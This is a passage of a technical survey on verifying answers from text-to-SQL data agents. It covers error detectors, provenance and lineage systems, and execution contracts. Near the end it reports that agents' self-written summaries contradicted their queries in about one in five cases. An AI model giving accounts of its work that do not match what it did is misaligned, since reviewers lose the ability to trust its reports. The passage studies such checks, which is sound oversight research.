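The guarantee also depends on correct labels. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) set a 10% error limit for models answering 508 Spider questions, and labelled the answers by the usual comparison with gold results on one database. Two SQL experts, who did not know the automatic verdicts, then checked two of the models and judged that they had returned wrong answers to 20.0% and 17.2% of the questions.

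Comparing results on many databases, as in the test suites described earlier, did not reliably identify wrong answers. The experts judged that only about 37% of the answers this stricter test rejected were wrong, as were 15 to 18% of those it accepted. A company that wants a guarantee would need people to carefully label a sample of its own questions.

*Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (2025) applies a related method earlier, while the model is choosing tables and columns, to detect points where the model is likely to choose wrongly. This could catch a wrong table before the model writes any SQL, but a guarantee about table choice does not cover errors in the filters or arithmetic.

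### One detector, two error rates

How useful a flag is depends heavily on how often the agent is wrong. ErrorLLM's published results give a catch rate of 76% and a false alarm rate of 15%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers from each of two agents, one wrong 30% of the time and the other 5%.

| | 30% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 300 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 229 | 38 |
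| False alarms | 105 | 142 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 69% | 21% |
| Answers accepted | 666 | 820 |
| Errors left among accepted answers | 71 (10.7%) | 12 (1.5%) |

With the weaker agent, about two in three of the detector's flags point to a real error. With the better agent, the same detector is right only slightly more than one time in five, because there are far more right answers to flag by mistake. People who keep investigating flags and finding nothing wrong may well stop taking them seriously.

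A low false alarm rate therefore matters more as agents improve. For the agent that is wrong 5% of the time, the Google combination of three checks would produce 32 correct flags and 310 false alarms. Synthetic execution alone, with its corrected rates of 59% and 4%, would produce 29 correct flags and 40 false alarms. It would leave 21 errors among 931 accepted answers, or 2.2%. That is slightly worse than ErrorLLM's 1.5%, but synthetic execution would raise far fewer false alarms.

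The calculation assumes that the detector works equally well on both agents, but it probably works less well on the better one, because a better agent makes fewer of the obvious mistakes. SQLENS caught 76% of DIN-SQL's errors but only 45% of CHESS's. All the published catch rates for generated SQL cited here come from tests with models from 2024 or 2025, so they don't measure how well detectors handle the errors that current agents make.

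### Shared blind spots

A detector that uses the same model as the generator, or a similar one, may misread a question in the same way. Two comparisons suggest this happens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught between 8 and 43% of the errors in its own queries, but 86% of those in NL2SQL-BUGs, which came from other models. A self-check caught 29% of the errors in GPT-4o's queries, while GPT-4o caught 85% of those in NL2SQL-BUGs. The prompts and queries also differed, and Claude raised many more false alarms on NL2SQL-BUGs, so shared misreadings explain at most part of the gap.

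The Google results allow a cleaner test of whether different detectors miss the same errors. Direct critique and round-trip critique together caught 40% of errors, but would have caught 49% if they missed errors independently, so they tend to miss the same ones. Both methods ask the model to judge wording. Direct critique and synthetic execution together caught 54%, almost exactly what independence would give, even though both used the same model. Running the query on data seems to reveal errors that the model misses when it only reads the query.

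Venkat and Anjali found that a single answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the ranking of GPT-5.1's answers, even when five GPT-5.1 answers were already available. But models from different companies can agree on a wrong answer, as many did in the courier-app task.

### Definitions that nobody gave the detector

Suppose the example company subtracts refunds from revenue but hasn't written this down where the agent can find it, so the agent returns 120 for the South instead of 90. Checks on the joins and filter value find nothing wrong, because the joins repeat no rows and the value exists. The query looks like a sensible calculation of revenue to a model that reads it, and the round trip reproduces the manager's question. In synthetic execution, the model calculates the expected answer using its own definition of revenue, so it will probably leave out refunds too. If the agent answered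 the question five times, it would probably return 120 each time.

Venkat and Anjali give an illustrative case with a much larger error. Someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The query counts the rows whose location column names that state, and returns 2. The right answer is 213. The query misses most of the sites because the organization stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state at the start of each site's identifier. The people who maintain the data know this, but the database does not record it.

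A better model might treat the nearly empty column as unreliable and look for another source, as some agents did with the membership records in the food delivery test. But it could not work out the company's refund policy that way. Venkat and Anjali propose building checks from definitions that experts have approved. Such a check could compare each revenue query with the finance department's rule, once somebody has written that rule down.

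## What provenance and lineage record about an answer

A company can also keep a record of how the database produced each figure, so that anyone who doubts a North total of 250 can look up the orders behind it. Provenance records which input rows produced an output value and how the query combined them. Companies more often keep coarser records. Column lineage covers columns and transformations but not individual rows, and process records list the steps that ran. These three kinds of record differ a lot in which of the example company's errors they would expose.

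### Which rows contributed

*Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses* (Cui and Widom, 2000) defines the lineage of a result row as the input rows behind it. For each operation in a query, the lineage is the largest set of input rows that meets two conditions: running the operation on those rows alone returns exactly that result row, and every row in the set contributes to it. Applying this definition to one operation after another traces a figure back to the original tables.

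The second condition excludes rows that a filter discards. For the right revenue query, the lineage of the North total is customer c1 and orders o1 and o2, without the trial customer or order o3. When a query groups rows only once, another ordinary query can recover the lineage:

```sql
SELECT c.*, o.*
FROM customers c
JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE c.plan = 'paying' AND c.region = 'North';
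```

This query repeats the join and the filter, skips the grouping and keeps only the rows for the North. The software then splits the combined rows back into customers and orders.

The method requires no extra work until somebody traces a figure, but it needs the original data. If customer c2 moves to a paying plan next week, the same query will also return order o3, which the earlier total did not include. The sources may also be slow or impossible to reach by then, so Cui and Widom studied which extra tables a data warehouse should store for later tracing.

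Lineage lists each row only once. With the left join to shipments, the lineage of the North total contains the same two orders as before, plus three shipments. The list doesn't show that the query counted o1 twice, but a reader could find out by adding up the two orders, which come to 150, not the query's total of 250.

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes the source data that influenced a result from the places its values came from. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) gives an example from a database of travel agencies, in which a query lists the agencies that offer boat tours and one of the agencies listed offers two. The lineage of that result is the agency's row and the rows for both tours. Its why-provenance is two sets, each containing the agency's row and one tour's row, because either tour would have been enough to put the agency on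 the list.

For the North row at the example company, why-provenance consists of the sets {c1, o1} and {c1, o2}. These sets explain why the result has a North row, but not why its total is 150. Where-provenance identifies the cells from which the query copied a value. "North" comes from c1's region cell, while 150 has no where-provenance because the database calculated it.

### Products for joint use, sums for alternatives

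*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) replaced these sets with algebraic expressions. Each input row has a label, such as c1 or o1. When a query joins two rows, the expression multiplies their labels, giving c1·o1. When the query can produce the same result row in several ways, the expression adds the terms for each way. The North row in the right query has the provenance c1·o1 + c1·o2.

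The labels form a commutative semiring, which means they follow the rules of school algebra without subtraction. The order of adding or multiplying doesn't matter, and multiplication distributes over addition. Zero stands for an absent row and one for a row that is always available. Green and colleagues proved that the usual laws for rearranging queries, such as doing joins in any order, hold for labelled tables exactly when the labels follow these rules.

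Provenance expressions contain information that a list of input rows lacks. In one example, two result rows both depend on the input rows r and s. The provenance of the first is 2r² + rs, and that of the second is 2s² + rs. If r is unreliable, setting it to 0 removes the first result row but leaves 2s² for the second, which the query can still produce from s alone. The coefficient 2 means there are two ways to do so.

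Labels can also stand for the number of copies of each input row. If the input contains five copies of r and one of s, the first expression gives 2·25 + 5 = 55, and running the query on that data returns 55 copies of the row.

### Provenance of a total

Expressions like these explain why a row is in the result, but they don't explain a sum in one of its columns. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, showed why labels on rows are not enough. A total depends on which input rows are present, and n rows can be present or absent in 2ⁿ combinations. Listing a separate result for each combination would quickly become impossible, so they attached labels to the values as well. The correct North total is:

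```
(c1·o1)⊗100 + (c1·o2)⊗50
```

The symbol ⊗ pairs an expression with the value it contributes. The first term means that c1 joined with o1 contributed 100. Setting every label to 1 gives 150. The expression has one term for each joined row, so its length grows in proportion to the number of rows summed.

Two rules allow a program to rearrange such expressions:

```
(a + b)⊗v = a⊗v + b⊗v
a⊗(v + w) = a⊗v + a⊗w
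```

A separate annotation, δ(c1·o1 + c1·o2), records whether the North row exists. It equals 1 if at least one of the orders is present and 0 if neither is. The method works for sums, counts, minimums and maximums, and for averages computed as a sum divided by a count. It doesn't work for medians, because a program can't compute a median by combining values two at a time.

The next table applies the notation to the North total. In the last row, c1′ is the accidental second entry for customer c1.

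| Version | Provenance of the North total | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Right query | (c1·o1)⊗100 + (c1·o2)⊗50 | 150 |
| No filter on plan | (c1·o1)⊗100 + (c1·o2)⊗50 + (c2·o3)⊗80 | 230 |
| Left or inner join to shipments | (c1·o1·s1)⊗100 + (c1·o1·s2)⊗100 + (c1·o2·s3)⊗50 | 250 |
| Right query, c1 entered twice | (c1·o1)⊗100 + (c1′·o1)⊗100 + (c1·o2)⊗50 + (c1′·o2)⊗50 | 300 |

Without the filter, the total includes an extra term for customer c2. Setting c2 to 0 gives the correct total, 150, without rerunning the query.

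With fan-out, order o1 appears in two terms. The first rule combines them into (c1·o1·(s1 + s2))⊗100, which shows that the two shipments caused the repetition. If the system labels only customers and orders, the combined term is (2·c1·o1)⊗100.

Provenance can also separate harmful extra joins from harmless ones. If order o1 had shipped in one parcel, the join to shipments would have added a label to each term, but no order would have appeared in two terms, so the total would have been right. SQLENS's check for unneeded tables couldn't make this distinction.

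Provenance depends on how a query is written. Cheney and colleagues compare a simple query with one that needlessly joins a table to itself. Both return the same rows on every database, but a row with provenance t in the first has provenance t² + t·t′ in the second. A tool that compared the provenance of an agent's query with a gold query's would therefore flag some correct queries as wrong.

### Rows that leave no trace

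With the inner join to shipments, the result has no row for South and therefore no provenance for it. The North expression is the same as with the left join. If the manager had asked for one company-wide total, the inner join would also have returned 250, with an expression of three terms that do not include order o4. The reader would have to notice that o4 was missing.

In why-not provenance, which Chapman and Jagadish (2009) proposed in *Why Not?*, the user specifies a missing result and the system searches for the step that discarded it. For South, the system would follow customer c3, which passes the filter and matches order o4. It would then find that the joined row has no match in shipments, so the join to shipments is the cause.

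Another approach looks for the cause in the data. *Explaining Missing Answers to SPJUA Queries* (Herschel and Hernández, 2010) develops such explanations for queries with grouping and sums. In the example, the explanation could be that South would have appeared in the result if the shipments table had a row for o4. That is true, but it might lead the manager to look for a lost parcel when the fault is in the query.

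In *To Not Miss the Forest for the Trees*, Diestelkämper, Lee and colleagues (2021) also consider whether the query should have used different columns. This could help with wrong column choices, one of the most common mistakes found in the error studies. They report that their method often finds explanations that earlier techniques miss.

Explaining a missing row can take far more data than explaining one that is present. In principle, the query could have combined South's only customer with any of four orders and any of four shipments, and all 16 combinations failed. With a million orders and a million shipments, there would be a trillion combinations for that one customer. Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic use samples to keep such explanations manageable in *Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance* (2019).

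All these methods also need somebody to notice that something is missing.

### Correct provenance for the wrong definition

If the company subtracts refunds but the query does not, the South total of 120 has the provenance (c3·o4)⊗120. Every part of that expression is correct, since o4 exists, belongs to c3 and has an amount of 120. With r1 as the label for the refund, a query that followed the company's rule would give:

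```
(c3·o4)⊗120 + (c3·o4·r1)⊗(−30)
```

That comes to 90. Only someone who knows the rule can tell that the first version lacks a term. Why-not provenance wouldn't help unless that person asked about the refund, because the result already has a row for South.

Provenance can prove how the database computed a figure, but not that the manager wanted that computation, because provenance doesn't include the manager's question. The missing filter on plan is a similar mismatch between question and query, but it is easier to see because it adds a row containing the word "trial".

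Faulty source data can also have good provenance. When OpenAI's logging fault caused an undercount, a full list of the events behind the figure would have left out the events that the system failed to log.

### Column lineage and process records

OpenLineage is an open standard that data-processing software can use to report each run, including the datasets it read and wrote. An optional part of the report lists the input columns behind each output column, and can distinguish columns that supply values from columns that affect which rows the query includes or how it groups them. In the correct revenue query, revenue takes its values from orders.amount and depends indirectly on customers.plan, customers.region and the customer_id columns.

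Data catalogues, which help employees find and understand a company's tables, often display similar information. In the catalogue from the software company Denodo, a user can select a field and see which other fields go into it. The catalogue leaves out data sources the user isn't allowed to see. Row-level provenance makes permissions harder to manage, because a manager who is allowed to see regional revenue might not be allowed to see individual customers' orders.

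Column lineage doesn't include the values in a filter. If the query filtered for 'trial' instead of 'paying', its column lineage would be identical.

Process records describe what ran and who or what was responsible. W3C PROV, a 2013 World Wide Web Consortium standard, provides a general vocabulary for them. In PROV, an entity is a thing, such as a table, an activity is something that happens, such as a query run, and an agent is a person, organization or program responsible for an activity. For the manager's question, a PROV record could show that a query run used the customers and orders tables and generated the result, and that the data agent was responsible for the run and acted on the manager's behalf.

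PROV does not fix the level of detail, so an entity can be a whole table or a single row. Pintor, Costa and Moreira (2025) note in *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* that the GProM system can export row-level provenance in PROV format. The table below assumes a simpler process record, with the SQL text and the number of rows after each step. It also assumes that the column lineage includes join and filter columns, which not every tool records.

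| Error | Row-level provenance | Column lineage | Process record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter on plan | a term with trial customer c2 | plan is missing | no filter in the SQL |
| Filter for 'trial' instead of 'paying' | only terms with c2 | no difference | wrong value in the SQL |
| Left join to shipments | o1 in two terms | a shipments column appears | extra join, 3 rows become 4 |
| Inner join to shipments | o1 in two terms, nothing for South | a shipments column appears | extra join, 3 rows stay 3 |
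| Customer c1 entered twice | o1 and o2 each in two terms | no difference | 4 orders become 6 rows after the join to customers |
| Refunds not subtracted | no term for the refund | no refund column | no refunds table in the SQL |

Row counts can be misleading. The inner join adds a row for order o1 and drops the only row for order o4, so three rows go in and three come out.

The process record contains the whole query, so a careful reader could find any error in the SQL. But participants in the experiments often missed errors even when they could see the SQL. Row-level provenance has the advantage of pointing to particular orders, and it shows the duplicate customer even though the SQL is correct.

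### How systems capture provenance

Many systems capture row-level provenance by rewriting the query. Sen, Maniu and Senellart (2025) describe one such system, ProvSQL, which extends PostgreSQL. ProvSQL adds a column of identifiers to each table that a company wants to track. Before PostgreSQL runs a query, ProvSQL changes it so that a join also combines the identifiers of the joined rows, and a grouping adds up the identifiers in each group.

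ProvSQL stores the combinations as a circuit, a network in which each node is an input row or an operation such as a product. Because results can share nodes, ProvSQL doesn't have to write out every expression in full. It calculates each new identifier from the operation and its inputs, so the same query on the same data always produces the same identifiers. The documentation on PGXN, a directory of PostgreSQL extensions, lists separate functions for retrieving why-provenance and the full polynomial.

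GProM also rewrites queries, but it works as a layer between the user and databases such as PostgreSQL or Oracle. Smoke, a research database engine, instead records the links between input and output rows while its own operators run. This avoids rewriting queries, but a company would have to run them in Smoke.

Sen and colleagues tested ProvSQL on databases of 1 to 10 GB. Overall, queries took about two to three times as long with provenance as without it, and this ratio stayed roughly constant as the data grew. But the main set of 18 queries behind this result contained no sums or other aggregates, which managers usually ask for.

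The results for aggregates were more mixed. Only 6 of the 22 queries in TPC-H, a standard benchmark of business reporting queries, ran unchanged in ProvSQL, and none of those six ran in GProM. The two with high overheads took less than four times as long with provenance. Another, which calculates eight aggregates over the largest table, ran out of memory on databases larger than about 2 GB, even though the computer had 64 GB.

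On the simpler set of 18 queries, GProM ran out of memory on three and did not support two others. ProvSQL handled all 18, but the 2025 version did not yet support outer joins, including left joins. ProvSQL returns an error message when it can't track a query correctly, so it would presumably have returned one for the example company's left join to shipments.

Pintor and colleagues' DataProv system works with different databases and with Trino, an engine that can query several databases at once. This suits companies whose agents have to combine data from several systems. DataProv also handles queries nested inside other queries, and the researchers report that it was faster than earlier systems on many queries in the TPC-H benchmark.

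A filter on a total is harder to track. If the manager asks which regions earned more than 200, the query with the left join returns "North" because its faulty total for that region is 250. The total may not appear in the answer. DataProv can record the comparison between the sum and 200 as part of the row's provenance. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) presents a method for evaluating such comparisons, with a working implementation.

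The ProvSQL benchmarks measure running time, not storage, but the design allows a rough estimate of storage. Each identifier takes 16 bytes, and a node for a join of two rows needs three of them, its own and one for each row, for a total of 48 bytes. Ten million joined rows would therefore take about 480 MB for one query, not counting the terms of the sum or any indexes. An agent that runs dozens of queries for each question would fill a disk quickly unless the queries shared many of their joins.

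### Totals over ten million rows

A total over ten million orders has at least ten million terms, which would take 116 days to read at one per second. Even short expressions are easy to get wrong. In an example with seven input rows, Pintor and colleagues attribute a total of 220 to rows t1 and t5, although their tables show that it comes from t3 and t7.

People therefore need a summary, and the algebra provides one way to make it. A program can replace each customer's label with the customer's plan and every other label with 1. For the query without the filter, the second rule for ⊗ then merges the two terms for paying customers:

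```
paying⊗100 + paying⊗50 + trial⊗80 = paying⊗150 + trial⊗80
```

With ten million orders, this summary would still have only two terms, and the trial customers would be easy to see. But it would not reveal fan-out. A different summary could do that by counting how often each order contributes to the total. The table shows both summaries for the North.

| Version of the query | Summary by plan | Summary by order |
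|---|---|---|
| Right query | paying⊗150 | 2 orders, once each |
| No filter on plan | paying⊗150 + trial⊗80 | 3 orders, once each |
| Left join to shipments | paying⊗250 | 1 order once, 1 order twice |

The summary by plan makes the fan-out look like higher revenue from paying customers. The summary by order makes the missing filter look like one more ordinary order. Whoever designs a summary has to guess which errors are likely, and the summary can hide an error that affects some other property of the data.

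Random samples of terms have a similar weakness. If 1% of the terms come from trial customers, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one. Fan-out is much harder to find this way. Suppose the ten million terms come from a join that lists each of five million orders twice. In a random sample of 100 terms, the chance that any order appears twice is only about 1 in 2,000, so the sample would almost certainly look normal. Choosing 100 orders and looking up all the terms for each would reveal the duplication.

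### Python code and model judgements

The algebra covers operations such as joins, filters, unions and sums, but a data agent often exports a table and continues in Python. In the earlier example, the agent divided 250 by 370 to get the North's share of revenue. A system could link that percentage to the provenance of both totals if the script kept the connection. A script that fills in missing amounts with the average of all known ones is harder to trace, because each filled-in value depends on every order with a known amount.

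Cui and Widom (2003), in *Lineage tracing for general data warehouse transformations*, extended lineage to steps that are not ordinary queries. Their method uses what a developer knows about a step, for instance that each output row comes from exactly one input row. Without such knowledge, the method has to assume that any output may depend on any input. If nothing were known about the script behind the North total, the total's lineage would include every order, which wouldn't help anyone find the repeated o1.

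A language model's judgement is harder still to trace. For example, an agent might have a model label customer complaints as about delivery or billing, then count those about delivery. A system could treat each label as a new input row, so that every term in the count pairs a complaint with its label. A reader could then check the labels against the complaints. But the record would not explain a label the way it explains a sum, because no known rule leads from the text to the label. Running the model again might also give different labels, so the system has to store the original ones, along with the prompt and the model version.

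Row-level provenance also leaves out the choices an agent made before it wrote the query, such as which table to use or whether to subtract refunds. A process record can include the agent's stated reasons for these choices, but the model writes them itself, and they may not match the query, as in Dutta and Moharir's example. The software that runs the query can reliably record the SQL and the tables it used, but it has no comparable way to confirm the agent's reasons.

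## Tests of provenance and execution records as an aid to checking

The provenance of the North total can show that the query counted order o1 twice, but this helps the manager only if someone spots the repetition in the record. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to give some reviewers an answer with its record and others the answer alone, then count the errors each group caught. Most studies have measured something easier, such as how clear people found an explanation or whether a program could use it.

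### Explanations that people rated

*Explaining Natural Language Query Results* (Deutch, Frost and Gilad, 2020) describes NLProv, a system that explains query results to people who don't read SQL. It reuses the wording of the question and fills in values from the provenance. In one example, the query was for the organizations of authors who had published in database conferences after 2005. NLProv explained one of the results by naming an author from that organization and the title, conference and year of a paper. When many papers led to the same result, it could also summarize them, for example as 43 authors with 170 papers at 31 conferences.

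Sentences like these could expose a misread question. For example, if the system had read "after 2005" as "before 2005", an explanation might mention a paper from 1998. In the study, 22 non-experts rated explanations from 1 to 5 for relevance, clarity and, where a result had several explanations, detail. The averages were all between 4.5 and 4.9. The researchers did not ask anyone to look for errors, so the study did not test whether readers would notice a misreading. It also had no group that saw the answers without explanations.

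Participants rated the summaries as slightly more detailed than the full versions, even though a summary leaves details out, which suggests that the ratings are a poor measure of content. NLProv also can't explain sums or counts, so it couldn't handle the manager's revenue question.

### Small examples that expose a wrong query

*Explaining Wrong Queries Using Small Examples* (Miao, Roy and Yang, 2019) presents RATest, a tool that compares a wrong query with the correct one and uses provenance to search for the smallest part of the database on which their results differ. RATest writes the provenance of a differing result as a logical formula, and a solver finds the fewest rows that satisfy it.

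Two rows, customer c2 and order o3, are enough to expose the missing filter on plan in the revenue query. On those rows, the correct query returns nothing and the faulty one returns 80 for the North. Exposing the error from the left join to shipments takes four rows: customer c1, order o1 and its two shipments. The correct total is 100, and the faulty query returns 200.

The researchers offered RATest to about 170 students in a university database course. The homework had ten problems about bars, drinkers and beers, and students could choose to use RATest on five of them. On three of those five, nearly everyone got full marks with or without it. The table shows average scores out of 100 on the other two, and on two problems for which RATest was not available.

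| Problem | RATest available | Non-users | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most frequent visitor to each bar | yes | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| Drinkers who go only to bars that serve only beers they like | yes | 89.8 | 94.4 |
| The same, but with "some beers they like" | no | 88.3 | 93.6 |
| Pairs of bars where one serves everything the other does, and more | no | 85.5 | 85.4 |

In the last two rows, "users" means students who had used RATest on the second problem. They did better on the similar third problem but no better on the fourth, which needs a different approach. From this, Miao and colleagues argue that greater diligence alone can't explain the higher scores.

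The argument is reasonable, but the differences are small. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.1 for the first problem and 0.3 for the second, so both gaps could be due to chance. The students also chose whether to use the tool. Among users, those who started five to seven days before the deadline averaged 97 on the fourth problem, while those who started on the last day averaged 65. The researchers had no start times for non-users.

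An automatic grader had already told the students that their queries were wrong, so the experiment tested how well people find and fix an error they know about. RATest also needs the correct query, which nobody has in day-to-day use. APEL, the system that has people choose between results on tiny databases, doesn't need the correct query because it compares candidate queries with one another.

A follow-up, *Understanding Queries by Conditional Instances* (2022), replaced the specific values in such examples with general conditions, such as one price being lower than another. Its study of 64 students compared these abstract examples with RATest's concrete ones. This comparison can show which kind of example explains a bug better, but not how much either helps someone who would otherwise see only the answer.

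### Provenance as evidence for a model

*Grounding Natural Language to SQL Translation with Data-Based Self-Explanations* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes CycleSQL, a system that gives provenance-based explanations to a model instead of a person. It works with text-to-SQL models that can propose several queries for one question. CycleSQL runs the first query, picks one row of the result, and rewrites the query without its sums and grouping to retrieve the input rows behind that row. Fixed rules then turn those rows and the query's conditions into a short explanation.

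A small language model, trained on about 30,000 right and wrong examples from Spider, checks whether the explanation fits the question. If it doesn't, CycleSQL tries the next query. If no query passes, CycleSQL goes back to the first one.

On Spider's validation questions, CycleSQL raised accuracy from 72.8% to 77.8% for GPT-3.5, from 77.9% to 79.8% for GPT-4, and from 79.4% to 82.0% for the largest version of RESDSQL. With a perfect judge, RESDSQL would have reached 86.9%, so CycleSQL achieved about a third of the possible gain.

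Basing the explanations on the data seems to matter. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 explain each query from the SQL and table descriptions alone, and trained a judge on those explanations in the same way. With these explanations, the gains were unreliable, and a smaller version of RESDSQL sometimes did worse than it had without checking.

This is fairly good evidence that a program can use provenance to choose better queries, but not much evidence about human review. Fan and colleagues also don't report what share of wrong queries the judge rejected.

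One of CycleSQL's failures would mislead a human reader as well. For the question of how many friends Kyle has, which also caused trouble in the APEL experiment, CycleSQL generated the same explanation for the right and wrong queries, even though they joined the tables on different columns. Its explanations could also hide fan-out. For the left join to shipments, the rewritten query would return order o1 twice, but a sentence such as "for paying customers in the North, revenue is 250 in total" would not show the repetition.

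The researchers also asked 20 computer science students to rate explanations of five queries, and 14 found CycleSQL's easier to understand than GPT-3.5's. The students thought such explanations might help them detect mistakes, but nobody tested whether they did.

### The few sentences behind an answer

Some of the information a data agent needs is in documents, not tables. The example company's refund rule might be in a long accounting manual, and an agent might read it and report that revenue excludes refunds. That step has no SQL to trace, so a reviewer would want to see the sentences in the manual that led to the answer.

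*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) proposes a test for sentences selected as the provenance of a model's answer. The same model receives the same question again, with only the selected sentences instead of the whole text. The selection passes if the new answer is equivalent to the original. Another model call decides whether two differently worded answers are equivalent.

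The researchers first asked models to list the sentences behind their own answers, using 500 questions from each of five collections of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles, contracts and medical texts. On average, 35% of GPT-4o mini's lists failed the test, as did 26% of GPT-4o's and nearly half of Gemini 2 Flash's. The paper summarizes the failure rate as "roughly half", which is too high for the two GPT models.

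A list that fails can still be useful to a person. For example, the model may need an extra sentence to interpret "we" as Amazon, but a reader who has just opened Amazon's annual report does not.

The researchers' own system, BLIP, finds sentences that pass. Trying every possible selection would take far too many model calls, so BLIP works in two stages:

1. It divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by how closely they relate to the question and answer. It adds blocks in that order until the model gives the original answer again. If this takes too many blocks, it switches to a binary search.
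2. It removes sentences from what is left, in growing batches if there are many, and keeps each removal that leaves the answer unchanged. It stops when removing any single remaining sentence would change the answer.

The final selections averaged 3 to 11% of the text, depending on the collection, and finding them cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question. All of them passed the test because BLIP is designed to return only selections that pass.

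Passing the test does not make an answer right. If the model misreads the accounting manual, BLIP finds the sentences that lead it to the same misreading. A person might then see that the sentences don't support the answer, but the test does not detect the error. A selection can also pass by coincidence. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when an article was published, and an entry in the article's reference list happens to contain the right year.

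Averages are a particular problem for business data. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, which is also the average of 3 alone, so BLIP could return one number as the entire basis for the answer. The researchers recommend ordinary SQL, with the database's own provenance, for questions that need logical operations on the data.

The researchers tested BLIP on two sets of questions about tables for which they knew the right rows. It found exactly those rows for 96 to 100% of the questions, compared with 58 to 83% when models named the rows themselves.

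Eight people then tried BLIP on questions about a police report, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial document. They saw each answer with the text BLIP selected, with passages from an ordinary similarity search, or with no supporting text. They rated BLIP's selections 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness and the similarity search passages 3.1. Without supporting text, they typically searched the document for about two keywords and skimmed 18 matches.

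This was the right kind of comparison, but the researchers measured participants' opinions. They do not report how many wrong answers participants caught or how many right ones they rejected. They also calculated their figure for "human review effort", 3 to 12% of the document with BLIP, from the length of the selections rather than measuring how people worked.

### Answers that cite their tool calls

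*TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to cite evidence while it writes. The agent answers questions about images using tools such as text recognition, web search and a calculator. For each sentence of its answer, it identifies the supporting tool call and the relevant part of the output, and says whether the sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference from that output.

The checks first confirm that the record has the right format and that the tool call happened. They then test whether the cited output is genuine and supports the sentence that cites it. In the final stage of training, an answer earned no reward if any of its citations failed a check.

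On 2,550 test questions, a model trained only to use the tools answered 70.9% correctly and made 4,949 tool calls. With TRACER, the same base model answered 78.2% correctly and made 3,486 calls. The score for traceable citations rose from 77.5% to 93.6% during the final stage. A language model did much of the judging, and no human reviewers took part.

Citations like these could save a reviewer time, because an agent may run many steps that do not affect its answer. In one case, the agent called the text-recognition tool, but no sentence in the answer relied on it. At a company, the same method could, for example, separate three queries that produced a figure from twenty exploratory ones.

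But each check compares a sentence with one tool output, so it could miss an error from an earlier step. When the example company's agent reported that the North had 68% of revenue, it had actually run the division that produced that figure, and the result supported the sentence, although the repeated order had entered the data two steps earlier. Yu and colleagues also point out that a valid citation doesn't prove that the model used the evidence to reach its answer.

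### Execution contracts

Dutta and Moharir propose a record that an agent commits to before or while it runs a query. An execution contract lists the tables, joins, filters, grouping, measure and assumptions that the agent intends to use, along with the query, the results of any checks and a link to the final answer. A simplified contract for the manager's question might begin like this:

```yaml
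question: revenue by region from paying customers
tables: [customers, orders]
join: orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id
filter: customers.plan = 'paying'
group_by: customers.region
measure: SUM(orders.amount)
assumption: refunds are not subtracted
```

Software can compare the contract with the SQL. If the query lacks the filter on plan or adds the shipments table, the two don't match, and the system can withhold the answer. Dutta and Moharir want the agent, by default, to write its plan before it sees any values, so that it can't adjust the plan to fit a plausible result. The comparison misses a mistake that the model makes in both the contract and the SQL, because a contract without the filter would match a query without it.

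They call the quality they want "trace integrity" and define it by seven criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Explicit | The record states the choices behind the answer, such as its filters and joins |
| Executable | It contains a query or plan that software can run or check |
| Schema-valid | Every table and column it refers to exists |
| Operator-faithful | The operations fit the question, such as an average where the user wanted one |
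| Replayable | Running it again on the same data gives the same result |
| Answer-consistent | The written answer follows from the result |
| Auditable | A reviewer can inspect the calculation and its assumptions |

Their experiment scored Claude Haiku 4.5's queries for 100 BIRD questions on four of the criteria: executable, schema-valid, operator-faithful and answer-consistent. The model wrote the SQL directly, after a short plain-language summary, or after a contract. A program compared the operations in each query with those in the gold query. The next table gives the counts for queries that ran, calculated from the published rates.

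| | SQL only | Summary first | Contract first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Right answers with an invalid trace | 11 (55%) | 13 (59%) | 11 (46%) |
| Wrong answers | 64 | 61 | 58 |
| Wrong answers with an invalid trace | 34 (53%) | 27 (44%) | 31 (53%) |

The researchers emphasize the second row. If half the right answers come from unsound queries, those answers may be right only by luck, like that of the earlier query with SUM(DISTINCT).

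Each percentage in that row is based on only 20 to 24 answers, and the 95% intervals (32 to 77%, 36 to 79% and 26 to 67%) overlap too much to show whether contracts help. The checker also flags some valid queries because it can't always detect that two differently written queries are equivalent.

The gold queries may also be flawed. These questions come from BIRD Mini-Dev, and Jin and colleagues found errors in 53% of the questions in an earlier version of that dataset. If a gold query contains an unneeded join that doesn't change the result, a better query without that join returns the right answer but appears to be missing a join.

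The last row of the table matters more for catching errors. Across the three versions, the checker flagged 92 of 183 wrong answers (50%) and 35 of 66 right ones (53%). It detected silent errors no better than chance, even though it had the gold query to compare with. Faulty gold queries probably explain some of this, because they cause both mislabelled answers and wrong flags. Even so, the experiment doesn't support using this kind of structural check to decide which answers to trust.

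### Captured records and model-written accounts

The same experiment also shows why it matters who or what produces a record. When the model wrote a summary first, 83 queries ran, but only 67 answers were consistent with both the query and the summary. So in at least 16 cases, about one in five, the summary and the calculation did not match. With contracts, 82 queries ran and all 82 answers passed the consistency check. A structured form may be harder to contradict than free text, though this is one small test.

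Software can record a task's execution without relying on a model's account of it. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in scientific computing. Some of the software monitors databases and file systems without any change to the program that uses them. Small additions to the code capture individual functions. Each record lists a task's inputs and outputs, its start and end times, and whether it finished. RADAR, which checks each step of a data agent, stores similar records.

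| Record | What produces it | What a reviewer can learn from it | What it leaves open |
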